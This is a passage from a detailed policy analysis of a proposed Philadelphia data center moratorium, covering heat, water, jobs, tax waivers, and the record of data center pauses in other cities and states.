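The study found that the temperature jumped around the opening date, whereas warming from new roofs and roads should build gradually during construction. Masley admits he cannot fully explain the jump. Waste heat doesn't explain it well either, because operators usually switch on servers over months or years. Overall, the study gives little reason to expect the air in a Philadelphia neighborhood to become 15 degrees hotter.

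ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes much more relevant measurements by Arizona State University researchers near Phoenix. From June to October 2025, they drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers ranging from 36 to 169 MW. They used several cars to compare the air upwind and downwind at the same time.

Air downwind of the data centers was 1.3 to 1.6°F warmer on average and up to 4°F warmer at times. The researchers could detect the difference up to a third of a mile away. This study tests the campaign's claim better because it measured air temperature and compared the upwind and downwind sides of the same building. But it covered only four sites in one desert city, and lead author David Sailor expects to find larger effects under other weather conditions.

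A 140 MW data center in Philadelphia would be within the range of sizes studied in Phoenix. If it used similar air cooling, the best estimate is that it would warm nearby downwind air by 1 to 2°F, with brief peaks around 4°F. A 500 MW campus would release about three times as much heat as the largest Phoenix site and could warm the air more, perhaps over a larger area.

Even a degree or two matters in a heat wave, particularly for people who cannot afford air conditioning. Neighbors who have it would use more electricity and release more heat outdoors. The researchers suggest reducing the heat with better cooling layouts and belts of trees or parks. HRP already plans to plant 10,000 trees at the Bellwether District, although Perrin's article does not give their locations.

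The land surface there will get hot with or without a data center, since HRP plans to cover much of the site with warehouses and asphalt. A fair comparison is therefore between a data center and a warehouse, and the main difference is the heat from the servers.

### How much water would it use?

Evaporative cooling removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat for each gallon of water that evaporates. A data center that draws 1 MW all day produces 24,000 kilowatt-hours of heat, so it would evaporate about 9,400 gallons.

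It would also need water to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind, which could bring the total to about 12,500 gallons a day per megawatt. The table applies this range to the two sizes in PECO's plans, assuming each data center runs at full power.

| Cooling design | 140 MW (gallons a day) | 500 MW (gallons a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative all year | 1.3–1.8 million | 4.7–6.3 million |
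| Evaporative on the hottest tenth of days, averaged over the year | 130,000–180,000 | 470,000–630,000 |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | Very little for cooling | Very little for cooling |

The petition's figure of hundreds of thousands of gallons a day is therefore realistic for some designs and too low for others. The five million gallons that campaign organizers mentioned in June is plausible for a 500 MW site that cools by evaporation. At the low end, *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a Wisconsin Public Radio report that Microsoft data centers would use up to 8.4 million gallons a year, or about 23,000 a day.

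The Philadelphia Water Department supplies roughly 230 million gallons a day. A 140 MW data center with evaporative cooling would use less than 1% of that, and a 500 MW one would use 2% to 3%. Neither would be likely to endanger the city's overall supply under normal conditions.

A data center could still strain the pipes around the site. It would need the most water on hot days, when other customers also use more, and during a drought even 2% could matter. DEP expects the local water utility to update its drought plan when it takes on a customer this large.

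Concerns about data centers elsewhere do not always apply to Philadelphia. For example, a farmer near Vineland feared that the data center there would force him to drill a deeper well, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount*. Philadelphia homes get their water from the city, so a data center that bought city water would not dry up a neighbor's well.

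Air cooling avoids most of this water use by blowing outdoor air past hot equipment or coils. A closed loop can also avoid most of it if it carries water from the servers to dry coolers, which work much like a car's radiator. But "closed loop" may describe only the pipes near the servers, and those pipes can pass their heat to a separate cooling tower that evaporates millions of gallons. Shapiro's requirement for closed-loop cooling "where feasible" therefore does not guarantee low water use.

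Saving water usually takes more electricity. Dry coolers need large fans, and on hot days they may also need chillers to get the temperature low enough. If this equipment took an extra 10% of a 500 MW connection, the company would have 50 MW less for its servers. It would also use that power on hot afternoons, when the grid is under the most strain. Newer servers that can run on warmer cooling water need less chilling, so saving water takes less extra electricity.

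The choice of cooling also affects noise and air temperature nearby. Dry coolers tend to be louder than evaporative towers because they move more air, and they release all of their heat as warm air, as the Phoenix sites did. Evaporative towers put most of the heat into water vapor. A city that banned evaporative cooling to save water could end up with a louder building and warmer air downwind.

Philadelphia has plenty of water compared with Phoenix, so it might reasonably accept cooling that evaporates some water in exchange for less noise or electricity use. It could also ask data centers to use river water or treated wastewater instead of drinking water. PSR PA reports that such alternatives supply less than 5% of the water data centers use, partly because water quality affects how long the equipment lasts.

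Limiting the gallons of water a data center may use would protect the city better than just requiring closed-loop cooling. Council could cap both yearly use and use on the hottest day, and let the developer choose any cooling system that meets those caps and the noise limits.

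## Jobs, taxes and the use of the land

A large data center would bring Philadelphia up to 1,500 construction jobs and then perhaps a few hundred permanent ones. If built at the Bellwether District, it could also avoid most city taxes into the 2040s, so the city might collect very little tax from an expensive building.

### How many people would work there?

City planners estimated in July that building a large data center employs up to 1,500 well-paid union workers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Once it opens, a data center has about one worker for every 5,000 square feet, roughly 13% as many as a standard warehouse of similar size.

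For a million square feet, that means 200 permanent jobs in a data center and about 1,540 in a warehouse. But the plans for the Bellwether District show how much employment can vary from one industrial building to another:

| Use | Square feet per worker | Jobs per million square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (planners' estimate) | 650 | 1,540 |
| Whole Bellwether District (HRP's forecast) | 740–1,400 | 710–1,360 |
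| Data center (planners' estimate) | 5,000 | 200 |
| DrinkPAK canning plant (company's plan) | 8,000 | 124 |

DrinkPAK plans to create 174 jobs over three years in its 1.4-million-square-foot plant, WHYY reported. By the planners' ratio, a data center of that size would employ 280 people. A data center could therefore employ more people than a highly automated factory, though it would employ fewer than a busy warehouse.

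Floor area is also a rough guide to a data center's staffing. At Loudoun County's average density, a data center using the 140 MW that PECO's customer wants first would need 1.4 million square feet, and the planners' ratio would give about 280 jobs. Newer AI equipment might need only a third of that space, which would lower the estimate to about 90. The true number is probably in between, because staff have to maintain the power and cooling equipment however tightly the company packs its servers.

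### Would maintenance work close the gap?

Planning Commissioner Pat Eiding suspected that the planners' ratio missed some maintenance work. A count of a data center's own staff would leave out the outside contractors who often service its generators, chillers and electrical equipment.

No public study seems to have counted contractors' hours at a typical data center. The closest is an industry report that someone sent to the City of Phoenix during its debate on data center zoning. It estimates that each direct job in the industry supports more than six jobs elsewhere, though warehouse jobs also support other jobs. The estimate covers the whole country and includes construction, suppliers and businesses where workers spend their pay, so it is of little use in predicting who would service the chillers in South Philadelphia.

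A million-square-foot data center would need contractors to fill about 1,340 full-time jobs, or around 2.7 million hours of work a year, to match employment at the planners' warehouse. Even if contractors doubled the data center's workforce, it would have only about a quarter as many jobs as the warehouse. Eiding's question is worth answering, but the answer is unlikely to change which employs more people.

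### HRP's forecast of 19,000 jobs

HRP predicted in 2021 that its tenants would create 19,000 permanent jobs over 15 years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). By October 2025, its estimate was 10,000 to 19,000, Billy Penn reported. In March 2026, HRP's chief investment officer returned to "upwards of 19,000 full-time jobs" in a statement to the real estate news service CoStar (quoted in *From petroleum to wine*, Haynes and Capocelli, 2026).

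These projections come from the developer, HRP, which has used them to win public support. They assume HRP fills about 14 million square feet. If every building had as few workers as DrinkPAK's, the whole district would employ about 1,700 people.

Hardly any of the permanent jobs exist yet. DrinkPAK does not plan to open until early 2027, and its 174 jobs are less than 1% of the forecast. HRP's other major tenant, TerraPower Isotopes, plans a $450 million plant, according to PHILADELPHIA Today's *HRP Group* (2026). No tenant appears to have announced an opening by early December 2026, although cleanup and construction crews have worked at the site for years.

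HRP has also forecast 28,000 construction jobs, which helped it win over the carpenters', electricians', laborers' and steamfitters' unions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *South Philly refinery site owner wants more Keystone Opportunity Zone tax breaks* (2024). That total covers decades of building, so it is not comparable with the planners' figure of 1,500 workers for one data center.

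About four-fifths of the planned floor area is still open, so a data center would not necessarily displace another employer soon. Its 200 jobs would be a gain if the land would otherwise stay empty for ten years, but the city could lose more than 1,000 jobs if the data center took a parcel that a busy warehouse operator wanted. HRP has not published enough about its negotiations to show which is more likely.

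### Which city taxes would it pay?

The Bellwether District is in a Keystone Opportunity Zone, a state program that waives most state and local taxes to attract businesses to neglected land. The Philadelphia Code's *§ 19-3203. Authorization of Exemption, Abatement or Credits from Certain Taxes* sets out the city's part of the deal:

| City or school tax | What it normally applies to | In the zone |
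|---|---|---|
| Real estate tax | Land and buildings | Waived |
| Use and occupancy tax | Business use of property | Waived |
| Business income and receipts tax | A company's profits and sales | Credit for business done in the zone |
| Net profits tax | Profits of partnerships and other unincorporated businesses | Credit for business done in the zone |
| City sales and use tax | Equipment and services a company buys | Waived, except on motor vehicles |
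| Wage tax | Workers' pay | Waived only for people who live in the zone |

Nobody can live in the Bellwether District because the deed prohibits homes, so people who work there will still owe wage tax.

The zone also waives several state taxes, including the corporate net income tax. To qualify, a business must own or lease property in the zone, operate there and reapply every year, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Community and Economic Development's *Keystone Opportunity Zone Program Guidelines* (2025). A company that leaves within five years may have to repay what it saved.

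Most of the waivers were due to end in 2033. In October 2024, City Council approved a ten-year extension, subject to state approval. HRP argued that the zone would otherwise expire before many tenants could benefit from it, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia City Council approves extension of tax breaks*. The company also said it needed the extension to pay for demolishing an old tank farm across the river.

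The City of Philadelphia's *Keystone Opportunity Zone Properties* (2026) now lists 2043 as the year the tax waivers expire for most of the Bellwether parcels. The waivers for three lots still expire in 2033, and those at 3143 West Passyunk Avenue, the address planners gave for the potential data center site, last until 2040. A data center that opened there at the end of 2029 could get about 11 years of waivers. If a moratorium delayed the opening by three years, the data center would get about eight, unless officials extended the zone again.

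2600 Grant Avenue is not on the city's list, so a data center there would not get these waivers.

### What would the city collect?

The main figure missing from any estimate is the value assessors would put on a large data center in Philadelphia. Business income tax is also hard to predict because it depends on how much of a company's income counts as earned in the city.

The other taxes can still show how much the zone matters. In recent years, the real estate tax has been about 1.4% of assessed value, the use and occupancy tax about 1.2%, and the wage tax for city residents about 3.7% of pay. The table below applies these rates to two buildings of one million square feet each, using assumed property values and salaries.

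| | Data center | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed assessed value | $500 million | $150 million |
| Jobs and assumed average pay | 200 at $100,000 | 1,540 at $45,000 |
| Real estate and use and occupancy taxes | $13.0 million a year | $3.9 million a year |
| Wage tax | $0.7 million a year | $2.6 million a year |
| **Total outside the zone** | **$13.7 million a year** | **$6.5 million a year** |
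| **Total in the zone** | **$0.7 million a year** | **$2.6 million a year** |

Different assumptions would change the amounts, but probably not the pattern. A data center has an expensive building and few workers, so outside the zone it could easily bring in more tax than a warehouse. In the zone, wages are almost the only thing left to tax, so the warehouse brings in more. Even outside the zone, the city's separate ten-year abatement for new construction could remove much of the real estate tax at first.

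The table also leaves out payments in lieu of taxes, which the city can require from property owners in a zone. These payments are 10% more than the property's original real estate tax, and the school district gets 55% of them, according to Chalkbeat's *Philadelphia tax break program fails to deliver hoped-for benefits to students* (2024). City officials have said this gives schools more than they would get if the land stayed undeveloped.

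HRP expected to pay the school district $554,722 for six parcels in fiscal 2025, which implies a total of about $1 million with the city's share. In fiscal 2023, HRP paid the schools only $26,000, according to district data cited in Chalkbeat's *More developer tax breaks approved by Philly board of education* (2024).

Schools have the most to lose from the waivers because they receive all of the use and occupancy tax and more than half of the real estate tax. The district estimated in 2024 that the city's zones had cost it about $60 million since 2017, WHYY reported. The school board still approved the Bellwether extension unanimously, though one member, Joan Stern, asked for a long-term study of how the tax breaks affect the district.

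The campaign's Action Network petition says tax breaks for data centers take money from schools, which could happen at Bellwether. But a waiver costs the schools money only if the company would have built there anyway. Jeff Hornstein of the Economy League of Greater Philadelphia, a longtime critic of how widely the city uses these zones, supported the extension because he thought HRP could not market the refinery land without it. He may be right about warehouses, which can go almost anywhere near a highway, but a data center company might come without a tax break if PECO could supply the site with 500 MW.

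### The state's tax exemption for equipment

Pennsylvania has a separate tax break for data centers anywhere in the state. Once the Pennsylvania Department of Revenue certifies a data center, its owner, operator or a qualified tenant can buy equipment for it without paying sales tax. Before 2022, companies paid the tax and applied for a refund.

The exemption covers servers, routers and materials for the building itself. The state's rate is 6%, so a company that bought $1 billion of equipment would save $60 million, and more whenever it replaced its servers. If the data center employed 200 people, the exemption would cost the state $300,000 per job on the first round of purchases alone, assuming the company would have come without it.

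To keep its certification, an operator must meet investment and job targets within four years. These are generally $75 million and 25 jobs in smaller counties, and the investment target is higher in larger ones, according to MPL Law.

Liber, Ramm and colleagues (2026) reported in *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* that 16 data center locations, some of them around Philadelphia, held exemption certificates in November. City & State PA (2026) reported that the exemption would cost the state $188.4 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year and $517 million a year by 2030. Supporters say the exemption draws construction to Pennsylvania. Greg Vitali, the Democratic representative who sponsored a bill to repeal it, argues that companies as profitable as Amazon and Microsoft do not need it.

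The state House passed Vitali's bill 197–5 in June, but the budget lawmakers agreed to in July kept the exemption, according to Huangpu (2026).

Repealing the data center exemption might make little difference at the Bellwether District, because the Keystone zone also waives state sales tax on what a business buys for its own use there. The overlap could also weaken Governor Shapiro's GRID standards, because a developer that refuses them loses the data center exemption but might avoid much of the same tax at Bellwether through the zone. The state certifies businesses for zone benefits every year, so Shapiro's administration could try to close that gap, though it does not seem to have said whether it would.

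### The $10 million commitment to neighbors

HRP released its community benefits commitment in October 2024, days after Council approved the tax extension. Sixteen community groups signed it. HRP called the document a "commitment" rather than an "agreement," according to WHYY's *The PES refinery redeveloper signed a ‘community benefits commitment’ with 16 groups*.

HRP valued the package at $10 million, but the package guaranteed only $100,000 a year, or $1 million over ten years, in flexible money for community projects, which a new nonprofit distributes. The plan also continues HRP's education programs, which by then had provided 84 paid internships and 15 community college scholarships, Chalkbeat reported.

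Philly Thrive supported HRP's purchase of the refinery in 2020 because the company did not plan to use the land for fossil fuels. The group later refused to sign the commitment because it thought the terms did too little about contamination and future pollution, especially from trucks, according to Inside Climate News' *Developer of Former Philadelphia Refinery Site Finalizes Pact With Community Activists*. It also wanted a ban on harmful construction.

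A data center would probably bring less truck traffic than HRP's current tenants. DrinkPAK's zoning permit shows nearly 200 truck loading spaces, whereas a data center needs few deliveries once it is running. Residents would trade daily truck exhaust for a constant hum and occasional generator exhaust.

HRP's total contribution to the community fund depends on how much space it leases. A data center could therefore increase the money available to neighborhood groups, including those that oppose it.

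### What else could go on the land?

Besides the grocery stores and libraries that Sassaman mentioned, advocates have hoped for a park, housing or a mixed-use neighborhood on the refinery land, Perrin reported. The restrictions on the site rule out some of these uses:

| Use | Does the deed allow it? | Does the zoning allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, schools or parks | No | Rezoning would not remove the deed's ban |
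| Grocery store | Apparently | Uncertain; it may need a zoning change or variance |
| Library | Apparently, though children's use could raise safety questions | Uncertain; it may need a zoning change or variance |
| Warehouse or factory | Yes | Generally, though some factories may need special approval |

HRP has said that its industrial campus could include stores, restaurants and fitness centers, according to Billy Penn. A grocery store is therefore a realistic request. Even a large one would take up less than 1% of the planned floor area, so HRP could fit both a supermarket and a data center on the site. A moratorium would not by itself bring a supermarket or a library, because a supermarket needs an operator that expects enough customers and a library needs city money.

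Michael Miller of the design firm OLIN, who worked on an alternative plan for the refinery land, warned against giving a whole district to one kind of use and asked whether the public would have access to it. Council could press HRP on both points whether or not a data center comes, for example by asking for public paths and space for shops in return for any future tax extension.

The city owns 2600 Grant Avenue, and officials could ask nearby residents what they want there before offering the property to anyone. Council could rezone it if residents preferred something other than industry.

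## What have pauses achieved elsewhere?

Data center pauses elsewhere have usually led to draft rules within a few months and, in New Orleans, to a proposal to prohibit the largest facilities. Nearly all of these pauses began in 2026 and few have run their full length, so there is little evidence yet on how a three-year pause would turn out.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

In the latest national count, the climate company Relae (formerly Carbon Direct) found that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects from July to September 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Relae put the planned investment at $64 billion, McLaren reported in *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

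Two other organizations keep similar counts. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, published its first-quarter figures in *Q1 2026* (2026). Its second-quarter figures appeared in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Figures from Heatmap Pro, a market research service, appeared in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

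| Compiler | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Canceled | – | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro's total for the summer is twice Relae's. Heatmap Pro surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local news, and it considers its figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment. A few very large projects could explain much of the difference. Relae's 16 projects average $4 billion, so a single $20 billion campus that appeared only on Heatmap Pro's list would account for almost a third of the gap.

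The difference between "blocked" and "delayed" matters even more, because a delayed project may open a year late at its full size, yet its whole value counts toward Data Center Watch's total. News coverage sometimes drops the distinction. Uko's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026), for example, describes the combined total as blocked in its headline. Even a withdrawal may not be final. The King of Prussia developer withdrew his plan but is still suing to build there.

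Announced values are also a poor measure of what companies would have spent. A developer can announce a multibillion-dollar campus before it has a tenant or a power supply, and the figure may include servers for later phases that it never builds. Reported totals can also contain errors, such as the $271 million that Johnson's article gives for the period since 2024. This should presumably be $271 billion, because a single quarter accounted for $64 billion.

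Heatmap Pro and Data Center Watch sell their research, so they benefit if opposition looks like a serious business risk. But all three organizations find that opposition affects tens of billions of dollars' worth of projects every quarter. The Philadelphia campaign is part of a large movement, in which Data Center Watch has identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states.

Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that construction starts were still rising despite cancellations and moratoriums.

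### How did towns stop them?

Relae's breakdown of how the 16 projects were stopped is more useful to Philadelphia than its dollar total. Local governments formally denied seven individual projects, developers withdrew five, and local zoning bans stopped four.

Philadelphia could not use that method at the Bellwether District if, as seems likely, the zoning allows a data center there by right. Heatmap Pro found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled. Philadelphians might not have odds that good if they waited for an application and then fought it. They would have a better chance if Council changed the zoning first.

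### What do the polls measure?

Reports of a sharp rise in opposition are based mainly on a University of Pennsylvania survey, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online, from June 16 to July 19. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

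Survey respondents were asked whether they would support or oppose the construction of new data centers in their area. Opposition was 61%, up from 49% in a survey from February and March. That is a rise of 12 percentage points, or about a quarter in relative terms. Support fell from 21% to 14%, and another 25% neither supported nor opposed construction.

Other polls found higher opposition, partly because their questions were structured differently. Gallup surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone from March 2 to 18 and found about seven in ten opposed, according to The Washington Times (2026). Annenberg found 49% opposed and 21% in favor around the same time, but leaving out respondents who took neither side raises the opposed share to 70%, which matches Gallup. The two polls probably found similar attitudes, and Annenberg's middle option gave undecided people a way to avoid taking a side.

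The same calculation for the summer survey gives 81% opposed, so the increase still looks real. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) covers a Decision Desk poll that found 69% opposed and a Heatmap Pro poll of 2,045 registered voters in mid-August that found 75% opposed. However, Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, finds that many people still do not know much about the subject.

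Opposition may be higher in Philadelphia, which is heavily Democratic, than in the country as a whole. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of Democrats and 70% of adults under 30 opposed local construction, as did smaller majorities of Republicans (54%) and independents (53%).

People who oppose a data center nearby also don't necessarily support a moratorium. They might accept a data center in the middle of the Bellwether District, or prefer strict rules to a three-year halt. None of these polls asked about Philadelphia's proposal.

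### Five pauses compared

The table shows how one state and four cities have used a pause. It covers results up to early December 2026 where news was available, but the latest detailed news is from September for Baltimore and October for Cleveland.

| Place | Length | What it halts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Up to a year, according to the governor | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | State review under way; a stricter bill is heading to the governor |
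| Baltimore | One year from May 2026 | Data centers of 10 MW or more | Council is considering a bill to allow them with special approval |
| Cleveland | Three months, with 90 more days planned | New standalone data centers | City is still drafting rules |
| Birmingham, Alabama | Six months | New data centers | New zoning rules |
| New Orleans | One year from January 2026 | New data centers | Planning staff backed a prohibition on large facilities |

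### New York's statewide pause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, making New York the first state to pause data center permits statewide. According to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests that were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May. More than 8 gigawatts of those requests were added in 2025.

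The pause covers environmental permits that the state has discretion to refuse. It lasts until the state finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and the places where companies build them. Hochul said this would take up to a year, and news reports such as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) described the pause as lasting that long. But Foley, a law firm, points out that the order has no fixed deadline. The pause could therefore last more than a year if the study does.

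Several kinds of project can still go ahead:

- **Exempt uses:** data centers mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. This includes Empire AI, a research consortium, and facilities for quantum computing, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.
- **Earlier applications:** projects whose state applications officials had already declared complete by July 14.
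- **Local-only projects:** data centers that need local approval but no discretionary state environmental permit.

Speakers at Philadelphia's July planning meeting asked for a moratorium like New York's, which withholds state permits and leaves local zoning alone. Philadelphia's Council could not withhold state permits and would use local zoning instead.

New York also gave developers less chance to avoid the pause than a Philadelphia bill would. Hochul's order took effect as soon as she signed it, and it stopped projects whose applications had been filed but were incomplete. A Philadelphia bill would not affect permits until a Council committee approved it, and developers could file applications in the meantime.

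Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reported that New York's moratorium halted $10 billion of development. Most of that development is only delayed for now, since companies could resume once the study is finished. Business groups warned that the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, 2026). The moratorium is less than five months old, so it is too early to tell whether companies will wait or build elsewhere.

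The order also gave a state agency 60 days to write guidance for towns that negotiate benefits with developers. The guidance seems to have come out roughly on schedule, since *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) linked to news of new state guidelines on data center development.

New York lawmakers want the state's moratorium to go further. On June 4 they passed a bill for a one-year pause that would apply to data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill would also put large data centers in their own electric and water rate classes and require public hearings before future permits. Six months later, in early December, it was only just on its way to Hochul's desk, Dalban reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

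Philadelphia could face a similar delay. A governor or mayor can impose a short pause in a day, but permanent rules on rates and hearings can take much longer, even after legislators have agreed on them.

### Baltimore and Cleveland

Baltimore is the closest comparison to Philadelphia in this group because it is a large, older East Coast city in the same regional power market. Three months after its council voted for a one-year halt, the city's planning commission held a hearing on permanent rules. Council Bill 26-0174, from Councilmember Phylicia Porter, would require conditional use approval and a health equity assessment for each new data center, according to *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill* (Alvarez, 2026).

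Residents at the August 27 hearing objected that the bill would allow data centers, and they wanted a full ban. A council committee took up the bill on September 24, and the council was still weighing new rules during the moratorium, according to Opilo's *What we learned this week about Baltimore’s plans for data centers* (2026).

The coalition in Philadelphia could split in the same way once Council had a bill that allowed some data centers.

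Cleveland also paused new data centers, but in October a councilmember said the city needed 90 more days to write its rules, according to *Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers* (Castele, 2026). With the extension, the pause would last about six months, a sixth as long as the three-year pause Philadelphia's organizers want.

The extension could mean that three months was unrealistic or that officials worked slowly because they knew they could ask for more time. Either way, a city that chooses a short pause should schedule any extension vote well before the pause expires. If Philadelphia let a pause lapse even briefly, a developer could file under the current code.

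### Birmingham and New Orleans

Birmingham's pause is the clearest example of the sequence supporters describe. The city suspended new data centers for six months, and zoning rules followed. It is too soon to judge how well the rules protect residents, because that depends on how the city applies them to a large project.

Under the planning staff's proposal, the pause in New Orleans could end in a permanent ban on the kind of data center that worries Philadelphians most.

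The one-year pause in New Orleans expires in January 2027, so the city will soon have to adopt the rules, extend the pause or let it lapse. Philadelphia's Council should watch what New Orleans decides. But Philadelphia might not be able to copy the prohibition, even if New Orleans adopts it and it survives in court, because Pennsylvania law limits a city's power to exclude a lawful use.

### Pausing before anyone applies

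Philadelphia would not be unusual in pausing without a proposal. Data Center Watch's September briefing lists several places that did so, for very different lengths of time:

| Place | Length | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six months | Neighboring towns had heard from developers |
| Superior, Wisconsin | One year | Google had proposed a $2 billion data center in the next town, across the Minnesota border |
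| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18 months | Officials wanted time to write land-use and environmental standards |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Through 2031 | Officials were concerned about the local water supply |

These examples show that a moratorium can make sense before a developer applies. Officials in Harpersville and Superior saw companies looking nearby and acted before their own towns received a proposal. Philadelphia has a stronger reason to act than either town, because someone has asked PECO for 500 MW inside the city.

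Pauses elsewhere give less support to a three-year pause. Only Independence County's is longer, and the county adopted it because of a limited water supply, which may not improve in a year or two. Philadelphia lacks rules, which officials can write faster than they can find a new source of water.

### Proposals for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and the country

State Senator Katie Muth's bill for a three-year pause across Pennsylvania does not appear to have passed before the state's two-year legislative session ended on November 30, 2026. All unfinished bills expired then, so a senator would have to reintroduce it in 2027. Lawmakers would also have to reintroduce the state bills on local six-month pauses and grid costs, unless those passed before the deadline.

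A state law would remove most of the doubt about whether Philadelphia has the power to pause data centers, since the legislature can grant that power. Unlike a city moratorium, it would also keep a developer from moving to Bucks or Montgomery County. But Governor Shapiro opposes a statewide halt, so a new bill would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

Groups in New Jersey have asked Governor Mikie Sherrill for a statewide pause. Philadelphians would have a direct interest in one because New Jersey shares the PJM grid with Pennsylvania. New York runs its own grid, so its pause does not lower demand in PJM, and could raise it if some of the projects waiting in New York moved to Pennsylvania.

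Maine fell one House vote short of a statewide halt in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch, which counted moratorium proposals in 14 states in the first quarter. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a pause on grid connections. Abbott is a Republican and Hochul is a Democrat, so governors of both parties have backed pauses.

More than 500 groups have called for a national halt. It is unlikely to become law soon, because President Trump has mocked communities that reject data centers and could veto it.

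### The November elections

Data centers were a visible issue in the November 2026 elections, but it is hard to show that they decided many races. Data Center Watch reported that seventeen ballot measures on data centers had advanced by late September. The measures covered zoning, noise, energy and water use, and whether voters should have to approve new projects. Most voters probably did not have one on their ballot, so McLaren's claim that these measures "ruled" the midterms seems too strong.

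Before the vote, Data Center Watch saw limited evidence that the issue consistently determined who won. Later reporting was broadly similar. According to Planetizen's summary, an analysis by the Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found mixed effects in rural counties with data centers.

Pennsylvania's race for governor was a poor test of support for a moratorium because a voter who disliked data centers could have supported either Stacy Garrity, for her call for a pause, or Shapiro, for his new conditions.

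The elections may have more effect on Congress. Democrats won both houses, and some of the party's leading House members then urged a national moratorium, according to Planetizen. They include Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which helps decide which bills reach the House floor. The House could therefore plausibly vote on a moratorium in 2027, even if Congress is not likely to pass one into law.

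The 2027 city elections matter most for Philadelphia, and the polls suggest that candidates would risk little by opposing a large data center.

### Did the pauses work?

The record is fairly good if the purpose of a pause is to write rules. Birmingham finished its rules, and New Orleans and Baltimore had detailed proposals within about seven months of their votes. Cleveland has been slower but is still working on its rules.

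The pauses did not necessarily cause the rules that followed. Allentown wrote strict standards without a moratorium, and the same public pressure that persuades a council to pause can also persuade it to regulate. A pause protects a city while officials write the rules, which is most useful in a place like Philadelphia, where a developer might otherwise move ahead before the rules are in place.

It is less clear how often pauses become bans. New Orleans is moving toward a ban on large facilities, and a Kentucky county has banned data centers permanently, according to a news report that Data Center Watch linked to. Baltimore's bill would not ban data centers, despite public pressure to do so. A company considering Philadelphia could reasonably see a moratorium as a sign that a ban might follow, but not as proof that one will.

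The hardest question to answer is whether pauses push projects into nearby towns. The national trackers' headline totals show how many projects opposition stopped, but not where the companies built instead. Displacement can shrink when a proposal in one town leads its neighbor to pause as well, as happened with Superior's moratorium.

A moratorium in Philadelphia could push data centers into the suburbs, which have few legal ways to keep them out. It could spare people in Grays Ferry from generator exhaust but expose people in a suburb to it. That might still reduce the total harm if the suburban site had fewer homes nearby.

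None of the five main pauses appears to have lapsed without any follow-up, but this is weak evidence because most are less than a year old. They also offer little evidence yet about lawsuits. Foley's account of New York's order mentions no legal challenge, but it was published only weeks after Hochul signed the order.

### Is three years too long?

The best argument for a three-year pause is that officials often need more time than they expect. Cleveland needed an extension, and New York's bill took six months to get from the legislature to the governor. In Philadelphia, a one-year pause that began in January 2027 could expire just before the city's rules were ready, while a three-year pause would leave plenty of time for delays.

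A longer pause would also let Philadelphia learn from other places. By 2028, New York should have finished its study, and Baltimore and New Orleans may have tried out their rules on real applications. If a court struck down one city's size limit or a developer found a loophole in its noise standard, Philadelphia could avoid the same mistake.

But a distant deadline makes it easier for officials to put off difficult decisions. The councils in New Orleans and Baltimore knew their pauses would end in a year, and both cities had proposals within months. A three-year pause in Philadelphia would also run well past the task force's deadline, so it would be hard to justify as drafting time.

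A moratorium's length also matters in court. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt on nearly all development around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners. But it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism." Philadelphia's 36-month halt would be much narrower. Owners could still build warehouses or factories, so a claim for compensation would be weaker, but the city would still have to explain why it needed three years.

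Council could set three years as a maximum and end the pause automatically when permanent rules take effect. If officials worked quickly, this would shorten the pause and leave no gap before the new rules, but it would give them little reason to hurry. Council could also require officials to publish draft rules by a fixed date and end the pause early if they missed it. That would add pressure but could punish residents for the city's delay.

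An 18-month pause, like Santa Fe County's, fits Philadelphia's schedule better. If it began in January 2027, it would last until July 2028, a year after the task force's deadline and several months after new rules could realistically take effect. Council could extend it if the work was nearly finished, but would have to vote before the pause expired.
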